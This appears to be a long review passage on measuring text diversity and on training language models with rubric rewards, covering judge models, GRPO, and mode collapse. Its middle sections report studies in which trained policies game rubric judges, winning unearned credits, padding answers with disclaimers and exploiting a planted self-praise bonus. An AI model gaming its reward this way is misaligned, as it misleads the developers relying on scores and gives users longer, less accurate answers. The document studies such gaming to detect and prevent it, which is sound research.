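The most common mistake in measuring diversity is ignoring length. Longer texts repeat more words, so they look less diverse. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for a sample of full news articles and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. A higher ratio indicates less diversity, but the difference here reflects the length of the texts, not more repetitive writing after the third sentence.

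One proposed correction, described in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), divides the number of different n-grams by the number one would expect from random draws:

adjusted distinct-n = different n-grams / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C))

In the formula, C is the total number of n-grams and V is the number of possible n-grams. The formula barely changes the score for pairs of words, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion pairs, and 10,000 random draws would almost never produce a repeat. Cutting every text to the same length works better, although adding a shorter text later means cutting and scoring all of them again.

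Adding noise to a set of texts can raise its diversity score. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala shuffled the words in each sentence of their sets, a diversity score based on self-BLEU rose from 80 to 97 out of 100. The embedding measures also rose, but much less.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *"I've Seen How This Goes"*, try to keep noise from counting as diversity. They use a language model to calculate how surprising each text is given the others, then multiply this by how plausible the texts are on their own. Random characters score close to zero. But with one of the two models they tried, scrambled text built on a few templates still scored higher than sensible text of the same kind (0.29 against 0.19).

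Embeddings have a different weakness in that they mostly reflect topic. Essays for and against closing the main street mention the same streets, cars and shops, so their embeddings may be similar. Parikh cites a re-examination of an earlier study in which 20% to 32% of pairs of truly different answers passed that study's similarity threshold. Embeddings can also pick up irrelevant features. In Parikh's pilot, an embedding measure rated one model the most unusual in content because its answers were wordy and heavily formatted. When it had to answer in one word, the model was more conventional than most.

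The choice of embedding program also matters. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance detected an uneven spread of topics poorly with one program and well with another. A program trained to recognise style couldn't detect variety of topic at all.

Unlike pupils, language models have a *temperature*, a setting that controls how often they pick less likely words. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show five endings that a model wrote for a story about a fire next door. At a low temperature, four of the five were "It was a fire." At a high temperature, the endings varied more, but one was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The diversity of two models' texts is therefore comparable only at the same temperature, and Parikh warns that the companies hosting models don't always apply the temperature a researcher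 requests.

The number of texts matters too, and dividing by it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model picks at random from five equally likely ideas. Ten answers will contain about 4.5 different ideas on average, or 0.45 per answer. Forty answers will contain all five, or only 0.12 per answer, so the same model looks almost four times less varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides this way but keeps its comparisons fair by drawing 15 answers for every method.

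### Do the measures agree with people?

Tevet and Berant ran the best-known test of diversity measures. They paid people to write five answers to a prompt, making them as different as possible, and then to choose one answer and rephrase it five times. A good measure of the diversity of ideas should score the first set higher. One prompt was the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A varied set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

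The table shows how accurately each method could separate the two kinds of set, using whichever cut-off score worked best. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embedding-based measures came fairly close to human raters, but word counts did not. When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead, distinct n-grams tracked the temperature better than human raters did, which suggests that a higher temperature mostly changes the wording.

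Khoriaty and colleagues point out a flaw in the test. The writers chose which answer to rephrase, and in the hardest part of the data they tended to choose dramatic ones. The two kinds of set therefore differ in more than variety, and a measure's accuracy could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to variety.

Human judgments of diversity are imperfect too. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant's raters gave varied sets low diversity scores if the writing was bad, and they struggled to compare more than ten texts at once. It helped to ask raters to judge the quality of one text first, then tell them to ignore quality when rating diversity. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's study, five trained annotators chose the more varied of two sets, and their agreement was only .45 (kappa).

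That study also makes measures of word overlap, such as self-BLEU, look worse than they are. On sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with the GPT-4o judge 48% of the time, while the best embedding measure agreed 81% of the time. But many of the sets were nonsense or shuffled words, and the researchers had told the judge not to count nonsense as diverse. On sensible sentences, the figures were 74% and 80%. Word overlap may therefore be a reasonable first check for a class of competent pupils.

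Diversity measures correlate more strongly when comparing methods than when comparing single sets. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared a judge model, embeddings and n-grams on 5,809 sets of ten responses. The correlations between them were .55 to .67 when the researchers averaged over many sets, and weaker for individual sets. These figures imply that two measures would rank a pair of methods in opposite orders roughly one time in five, so the choice of measure matters for comparing methods, although the paper concludes that it doesn't. The n-gram measures also reached their ceiling at a judge score of 2 or 3 out of 5, so they couldn't distinguish a fairly varied set from a very varied one.

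### A design for essays and for model outputs

The same design could compare pupils writing with and without a rubric, or a language model before and after training. Suppose a school wants to know whether the main-street rubric makes essays more alike. It randomly assigns 60 pupils to write with the rubric and 60 to write without it. Both groups get the same six questions and each pupil answers one, so each question produces ten essays from each group. To test a model, researchers would draw ten answers to each question from the model before training and ten from the model after training, at the same temperature.

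The school should set a narrow range of word counts in advance. Cutting essays to the same length afterwards is fine for counting n-grams, but it removes the endings, where the essays may differ most.

Next, readers who haven't seen the rubric or the group labels discard essays that make no sense or don't answer the question. Their standard should be low and separate from the rubric, so that it doesn't remove the unusual essays that the study is looking for. If nine essays remain in one group and seven in the other, the school can repeatedly draw seven at random from the nine, measure their diversity, and average the results. It should also report how many essays the readers discarded, because a rubric that helps weak writers write acceptable essays has a benefit that a measure of diversity won't show.

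The school then needs at least one measure for each kind of variety it cares about. It could use distinct-2 or the compression ratio for wording, and the Vendi score with a suitable embedding program for meaning. For ideas and structure, two readers could independently list each essay's main reasons and the purpose of each paragraph. This would take a few days for 120 essays and would also provide a check on the automatic measures.

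To see whether a difference could be due to chance, the school can shuffle the group labels within each question a few thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating every pair of essays as a separate observation would exaggerate the evidence, because just ten essays make 45 pairs.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the variety a model shows by default from the variety it can produce when asked. In *NoveltyBench*, models that could see their earlier answers and had to give a new one came close to the variety of eight human writers. To help explain a gap in variety between the two groups, the school could likewise ask each pupil, after the essay, to outline a completely different one. If the outlines are equally varied in both groups, the pupils with the rubric still had other ideas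 and chose not to use them.

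## How rubrics became rewards for language models, and how models game them

Developers teach language models much of their mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires a quick way to tell success from failure. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known one or run code against tests, but no program can check whether advice about chest pain is good.

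The obvious substitute is to have another language model give each answer an overall score. Such a score can understate how much better one answer is than another, as an example in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. A small model made two attempts at a mathematics problem that has no solution. The first was mostly sound but lacked the decisive step, while the second invented a derivation and guessed 337. A judge model gave the first an overall score of 0.70 and the second 0.55. With five weighted criteria, the scores were 0.77 and 0.23.

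Developers therefore split the judgement into criteria, as examiners had done. Three papers from July and August 2025 helped to establish the method. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. They reported scores up to about 30% higher than those from training on a single overall rating. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues turned each user's instructions into a checklist and reported gains on five benchmarks, including six points on one test of following instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Zenan Huang and colleagues reported a 5.2% gain on open-ended tasks with just over 5,000 training examples.

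HealthBench is itself graded by rubric, so a higher score on it is ambiguous in the same way as higher marks for students who were given a rubric.

### One training step

Suppose a user asks what to do about an ankle sprained yesterday. The rubric for this prompt has three criteria, weighted by importance, and a negative weight marks something the answer should not do. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers. A judge model then marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

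| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight | 5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends ice | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends running to loosen the joint | −2 | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

An answer earns the weight of every desired thing it does and every undesired thing it avoids:

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

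Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The sum Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative weights. Answer A gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, and answer B gets (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0.

The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

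The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has an advantage of +1. Training then makes the words of B slightly more probable after this prompt and the words of A slightly less probable. Real runs typically use 8 or 16 answers per prompt and thousands of prompts.

Neither answer recommended running, so that criterion added the same amount to both and did not affect the advantages, which depend only on differences within the group.

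Suppose answer B also states that every sprain heals within three days. This is false, but no criterion covers it, so B still gets 1.0. Training then makes both the false claim and the good advice about ice more likely.

Pupils often have the criteria in front of them, but in this kind of training usually only the judge reads the rubric. The policy has to learn from its rewards what scores well, which is slow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained model earned about 25% of the available reward from strict judges on medical questions. When they put the criteria in its instructions, it earned 75%. Training never brought a model that couldn't see the criteria close to that level.

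### Credits that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud's team, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to know how much of a rise in rubric reward reflected real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which cost substantially more.

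A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in the training, so its grades served as an audit test. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to mark as met. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

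exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward measured by the panel levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar climb of about 25 points in medicine.

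The rise from 39% to 65% is in the share of *new* credits that were false. Real improvements become scarcer as training goes on, so this share would rise even if the number of false credits stayed the same. The HealthBench scores are better evidence that the policy got worse. Under the weak judge, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper reports a quarter. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

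Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. They used macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a judge identifies both passes and fails. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was no better than the strong judge by the experts' standard, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved.

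The weak judge also did surprisingly well, scoring only about five points behind, but the answers in this comparison came from models that nobody had trained to get high scores from it. ETS's e-rater likewise did well until people tried to fool it.

The researchers collected 53,447 rejected credits and had a language model sort them by what had gone wrong. The examples here are invented:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. It recommended ice, say, when the criterion asked for ice and elevation.
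- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied, such as a warning it never stated.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but missed the point, for example by mentioning painkillers when the criterion asked for a maximum dose.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. People make them too, as Rezaei and Lovorn's graders did when they gave an essay marks for citations even though it had none.

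A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric))

The logarithms are averaged over tokens, which are words or parts of words. The gap is normally negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more the policy writes like a model that has been given the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at .91 to .97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

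### A higher score for a worse answer

A poor rubric can do harm even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

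Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points).

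The researchers blame what the rubrics rewarded. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something. Almost half of all the weight was for stating a particular fact, and the rest of the 90.2% was for lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add one to any medical answer without knowing anything about the patient.

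Adding another sentence to an answer may earn marks and will rarely lose any, because a rubric can easily list facts the answer should contain but cannot list every possible falsehood. The Texas supervisor who urged pupils simply to write more was following the same logic.

"Without the rubric" overstates the contrast, because the judges still rated five named qualities, including conciseness. They also had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These criteria were in effect another rubric, and an answer nearly three times as long was likely to do badly on it.

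The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though length affects it too because the scale counted errors. One or two minor errors earned a 5, and five or more earned a 1. The policy's answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of .20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−.01). The policy may have learned to say more without becoming less accurate per claim, but a patient who follows its advice is still exposed to more mistakes.

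The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the first set of prompts. This fits the explanation, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel of language models may share blind spots with the judges it was used to check. They trained only one policy in each configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Their evidence about inclusion criteria is correlational, and they suggest testing it by changing the weights, adding negative criteria aimed at particular faults, or updating the rubric during training.

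### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge model has several biases, which makes it hard to trace a particular trick to a particular bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. Another checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it was present. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format, and self-praise. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began collecting bonuses instead of improving.

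They tested each bias on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. On the dataset of general instructions, the policy started exploiting the special words at step 116 and self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the odds of the special words appearing were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (a ratio of 1.09), while the odds of self-praise were about half as high (0.53). The pattern is tentative because there are only six cases, but it is plausible, since training reinforces whatever accompanies success and so makes the policy produce the feature more often before it starts to exploit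 the bonus.

In the two combinations without gaming, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a judge model compares answers in pairs, one of the self-praising policies scored 10.5 and its counterpart trained without the bonus scored 8.5. A developer who checked only that test would have chosen the wrong model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge happened to favor what the policy had learned.

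A bonus of 0.5 is large in this experiment, because the researchers count any rubric score above 0.5 as success. Natural biases are presumably smaller and would take longer to cause this much harm.

### Making the rubric harder to game

A trick that satisfies a fixed criterion earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that reward less dependable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by being assigned easier ones.

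In the ankle example, dropping the criterion for ice would leave both answers with a reward of 1.0, so that step would not favour B. The researchers always keep at least three criteria, so they would not shorten a rubric this small. An answer that is better on many criteria will still score higher under almost any selection, but one that is better on a single criterion will score higher only when that criterion is kept.

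Rubrics often contain two criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so a model that games them still gets rewarded the other 75%. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters:

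| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, no dropout | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Best score, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Average over steps 400–600, no dropout | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average over steps 400–600, 50% dropout | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the right moment without dropout would have had a much better model than one who used dropout and continued to step 600. Dropout therefore mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop. Many can't, since the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Yang and colleagues also report that answers late in training stayed more varied with dropout.

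Both of their judges graded against rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether dropout helps with faults that no criterion mentions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults before training begins. One model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy every criterion. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for the word "Paris", an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Once one judge has confirmed the full marks and another has confirmed that the fault is serious, a further model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks. This cycle, which runs up to seven times, automates Wiggins's rule for catching bad criteria.

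Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers in full, the figure fell to 71.7%.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. *Rubric Armor* fairly describes this as indirect evidence of less gaming, since its experiments did not track gaming during training. The method also depends on a model to confirm each fault, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

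### A report that gaming is rare

Hong and colleagues found much less gaming than Mahmoud's team did. They say that fewer than 2% of their policy's answers scored highly through tricks such as formatting and keyword stuffing without being substantively correct, and that such answers became rarer during training. They credit a heavily weighted criterion in every rubric that checks whether the final answer is correct.

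The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the 2% is a share of all answers and the 39% to 65% is a share of newly earned credits. An answer can collect several false credits and still be mostly right. Hong and colleagues also don't explain how they got their figure.

Their explanation is doubtful too. They told the model that wrote the rubrics to include a heavily weighted criterion for giving the requested answer in the required form. They did not tell it to include one for checking the answer against a known solution. In the problem with no solution, the attempt with a guessed answer of 337 met only one criterion, "Produces an explicit final answer", worth 5 of the 22 points. Here the heavily weighted criterion rewarded the guess, and the other criteria kept the score low.

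Other features of their training may have mattered more. They used a strong judge, GPT-5.2. At every step, they compared the policy's latest answers with those of a stronger model and rewrote the rubric, so they could add a criterion if the policy found a new way to game it. They also worked largely on mathematics, where sound steps usually lead to a correct answer. In one analysis of competition problems, a correct attempt had about a 90% chance of earning a higher rubric reward than an incorrect one.

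The mathematics problems have known answers, which confirm that the gains were real. On a 2024 competition, the policy's accuracy rose from 24% to 65%. It reached 61% even with rubrics written once, before training, from the problem alone. So training on a fixed rubric doesn't always fail, at least when the criteria track correctness closely. Hong and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, where criteria are harder to verify, to future work.

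### Whether a rubric should list what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against errors and padding if rubrics reward inclusion too much. But the rubric-writing method in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) often removes such criteria. It deletes a criterion if a model judges that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy it, or if a weaker model's answers meet it clearly more often than a stronger model's.

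One of their examples concerns a user whose friend has eaten peanuts and has severe throat swelling. The method deleted seven criteria, all beginning "Does not". One of them penalised certainty about whether this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. An answer that plainly called it anaphylaxis lost marks, while one that said it "could be" did not, even though the plain answer is probably more useful in an emergency.

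The researchers then compared the rubric's ranking of eight models' answers with the ranking from a rubric written by physicians. In this showcase example, deleting the seven criteria raised the correlation between the two rankings from .42 to .93. Across four benchmarks, the first round of deletions raised the average correlation only from .395 to .408.

Tkachenko and colleagues still use some negative criteria. Their method also generates deliberately weak answers and adds criteria for their faults, much as *Rubric Armor* does. In another example, about getting a local anaesthetic in rural Nigeria, the method kept several "Does not" criteria. A policy trained on their rubrics scored 0.739 on HealthBench, compared with 0.708 for one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. But the two methods differ in more than the deletions, so the comparison can't isolate their effect, and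 HealthBench might not reveal bloated answers.

They defend the deletions by arguing that models rarely commit these faults and that no rubric could list every possible fault. Mahmoud and colleagues agree that no rubric could be complete. The argument that the faults are rare is weaker when the rubric is used for training, because the answers Tkachenko's team examined came from models that had not been trained on that rubric. A model may start committing a fault because training rewards something that goes with it.

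Keeping an apparently useless negative criterion also does little harm. As long as every answer in the group meets it, it adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average. The criterion starts to matter when one of the answers breaks it, which is when a developer would want it there. This argument doesn't apply to criteria that reward evasiveness, like the one about certainty, or to criteria that the judge often misapplies. Those affect the advantages from the first training step, so deleting them is sensible.

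## Whether rubric rewards make model outputs more alike

The variety left in a model's outputs after rubric training depends on how many different kinds of answer can score well and how strongly the training optimizes for the score. Researchers have worked out much of the theory but have published very little direct evidence about rubrics.

### What the theory predicts

A policy that chased reward without limit might end up repeating its single highest-scoring answer. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as:

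objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, averaged over the answers the policy now gives:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the policy that does best on this objective:

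π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In the formula, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Suppose a user asks for advice on giving up smoking, and the starting model answers in one of four styles. The list scores a little higher than the others, perhaps because the judge finds the required points more easily in a list. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy looks like this:

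| Style | Starting probability | Reward | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tips | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Short essay | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Questions and answers | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Letter from an ex-smoker | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

The effective number of styles (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 3.6 to 1.9. A single criterion worth a fifth of the points would produce a gap of 0.2, so a small preference in the rubric can remove about half the variety. If β were halved to 0.05, 97% of the answers would be lists.

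If all four styles earned the same reward, the exponential factor would be the same for each and cancel out, leaving the starting probabilities unchanged. So, at least in the ideal case, a rubric that many styles can satisfy need not narrow the model's outputs.

Narrowing also depends on which style the rubric favours, and is worst when the model already tends to use that style. If the letter had earned 1.0 and the other three styles 0.8, the ideal policy would write letters 45% of the time, and the effective number of styles would still be about 3.6, because the rubric would have offset the model's existing preference before creating a new one.

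GRPO exaggerates small gaps between rewards because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers scores 0.81 and the others score 0.80, it gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1.0. If a judge consistently scores lists slightly higher, that could therefore have a large effect on training when the answers are otherwise equally good.

### Why equally good answers can still disappear

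Researchers use the term *mode collapse* for a policy's concentrating on a few kinds of answer when many would do. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can happen even among answers with equal rewards. For a simplified policy that chooses directly between outcomes, they show that the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes during training at this rate:

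d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy gives good advice as a list 50% of the time and as an essay 30% of the time, each earning a reward of 1. The other 20% of its answers are bad and earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so lists and essays both have an advantage of 0.2. The push towards lists is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the push towards essays is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Training reinforces lists more often because they appear more often in the samples, so the gap between lists and essays grows.

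Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and their equation predicts no drift. In the example, the drift also slows as the bad answers disappear, because the advantage of the good ones shrinks. The proof also covers only training without a penalty that pulls the policy back. Still, real policies nearly always produce some worse answers, so some drift towards the most common good style is likely.

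*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the collapse was complete. A policy moved across a square with four equally high reward peaks and chose where to stop. After training with ordinary GRPO, it put all its probability on one peak. The published figures are averages over five runs, so every run must have ended on the same peak. This suggests that the layout or the starting policy favoured that peak, much as a language model tends towards some styles more than others.

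The KL penalty gives only limited protection, because it averages over the answers the policy *now* gives. An answer that the policy has stopped giving no longer counts in that average. If the smoking adviser stopped writing letters and kept the other three styles in the same proportions, its KL divergence would be ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.105. With β at 0.1, the penalty would lower the reward by about 0.01. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), would be infinite, but the usual objective doesn't include it. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during training. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the first but had much less effect on the second, which fits a policy that stays close to its starting point while dropping some of what it used to do.

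A real network also can't represent every possible set of probabilities. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this becomes a problem when β is small and the network can't represent the ideal policy. Among the policies the network can represent, training then favors one that gives even slightly more correct answers, however little its answers vary, because a small β puts little weight on staying close to the starting model.

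Two papers disagree over whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it does, since no answer's probability falls to zero under the ideal policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that it doesn't, whichever direction of the penalty a developer uses. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In the smoking example, the letter keeps a probability of 3%, so the model hasn't collapsed by the first paper's standard, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a list.

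### How alike model outputs already are

Model outputs were already very similar before rubric rewards became common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. The average embedding similarity between a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

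In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers have no proper baseline, since answers to the same request tend to have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ. In their own tests, a fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the similarity. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so the original study can't show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

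In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer's team collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the original study's data, the river's share was 90.2%. The example therefore survives the criticism, but as one cluster with many rare alternatives around it. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer's team tried, so the example exaggerates how alike outputs are in general.

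The causes are still unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of training data, or train on text that other companies' models wrote. Rubric rewards can't explain much of what they found, because several of the models they name, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, came out before the mid-2025 papers that helped establish the method. Researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on rubric rewards to find out how much the rubric adds to the similarity.

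### Preferences that favour the familiar

Many researchers blame the similarity of model outputs on an earlier training method, in which people choose between pairs of answers and developers turn the choices into a reward. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies from 2022 onwards and reports that this training consistently reduced variety in wording, sentence structure, meaning and concepts.

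The 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique, traced the loss of variety to the annotators who choose between answers. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the idea, annotators systematically prefer typical, familiar text, a tendency called *typicality bias*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts the evidence that annotators favour answers to which an untuned model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more of the same choices won't help, because a reward that captures annotators' preferences perfectly will also capture this bias.

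The formula for the ideal policy shows how this narrows the output. Suppose the four styles of smoking advice are equally good, but the reward includes a term for familiarity equal to 0.1 × ln π₀(y). If β is also 0.1, the formula squares every starting probability before rescaling. The probabilities change from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of styles falls from 3.6 to 2.9, even if no annotator dislikes letters.

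Rubrics might reward familiarity less than preference ratings do, because a judge checking whether an answer gives a helpline number has less room to favor the familiar than a person asked which answer is nicer. But if a language model writes the criteria with typical good answers in mind, the rubric may require familiar features. Researchers could test this by training one model on rubric rewards and an identical one on preference rewards, then comparing the variety of their answers. No such comparison seems to have been published.

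Further training doesn't always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models trained to imitate examples can produce outputs that are less or more varied than those examples, depending on the model and the data.

### A direct test on creative writing

In the most relevant experiment, Hou, Liu and colleagues (*RISE-RL*, 2026) compared the same model untrained, after ordinary rubric training, and after their own variant of that training.

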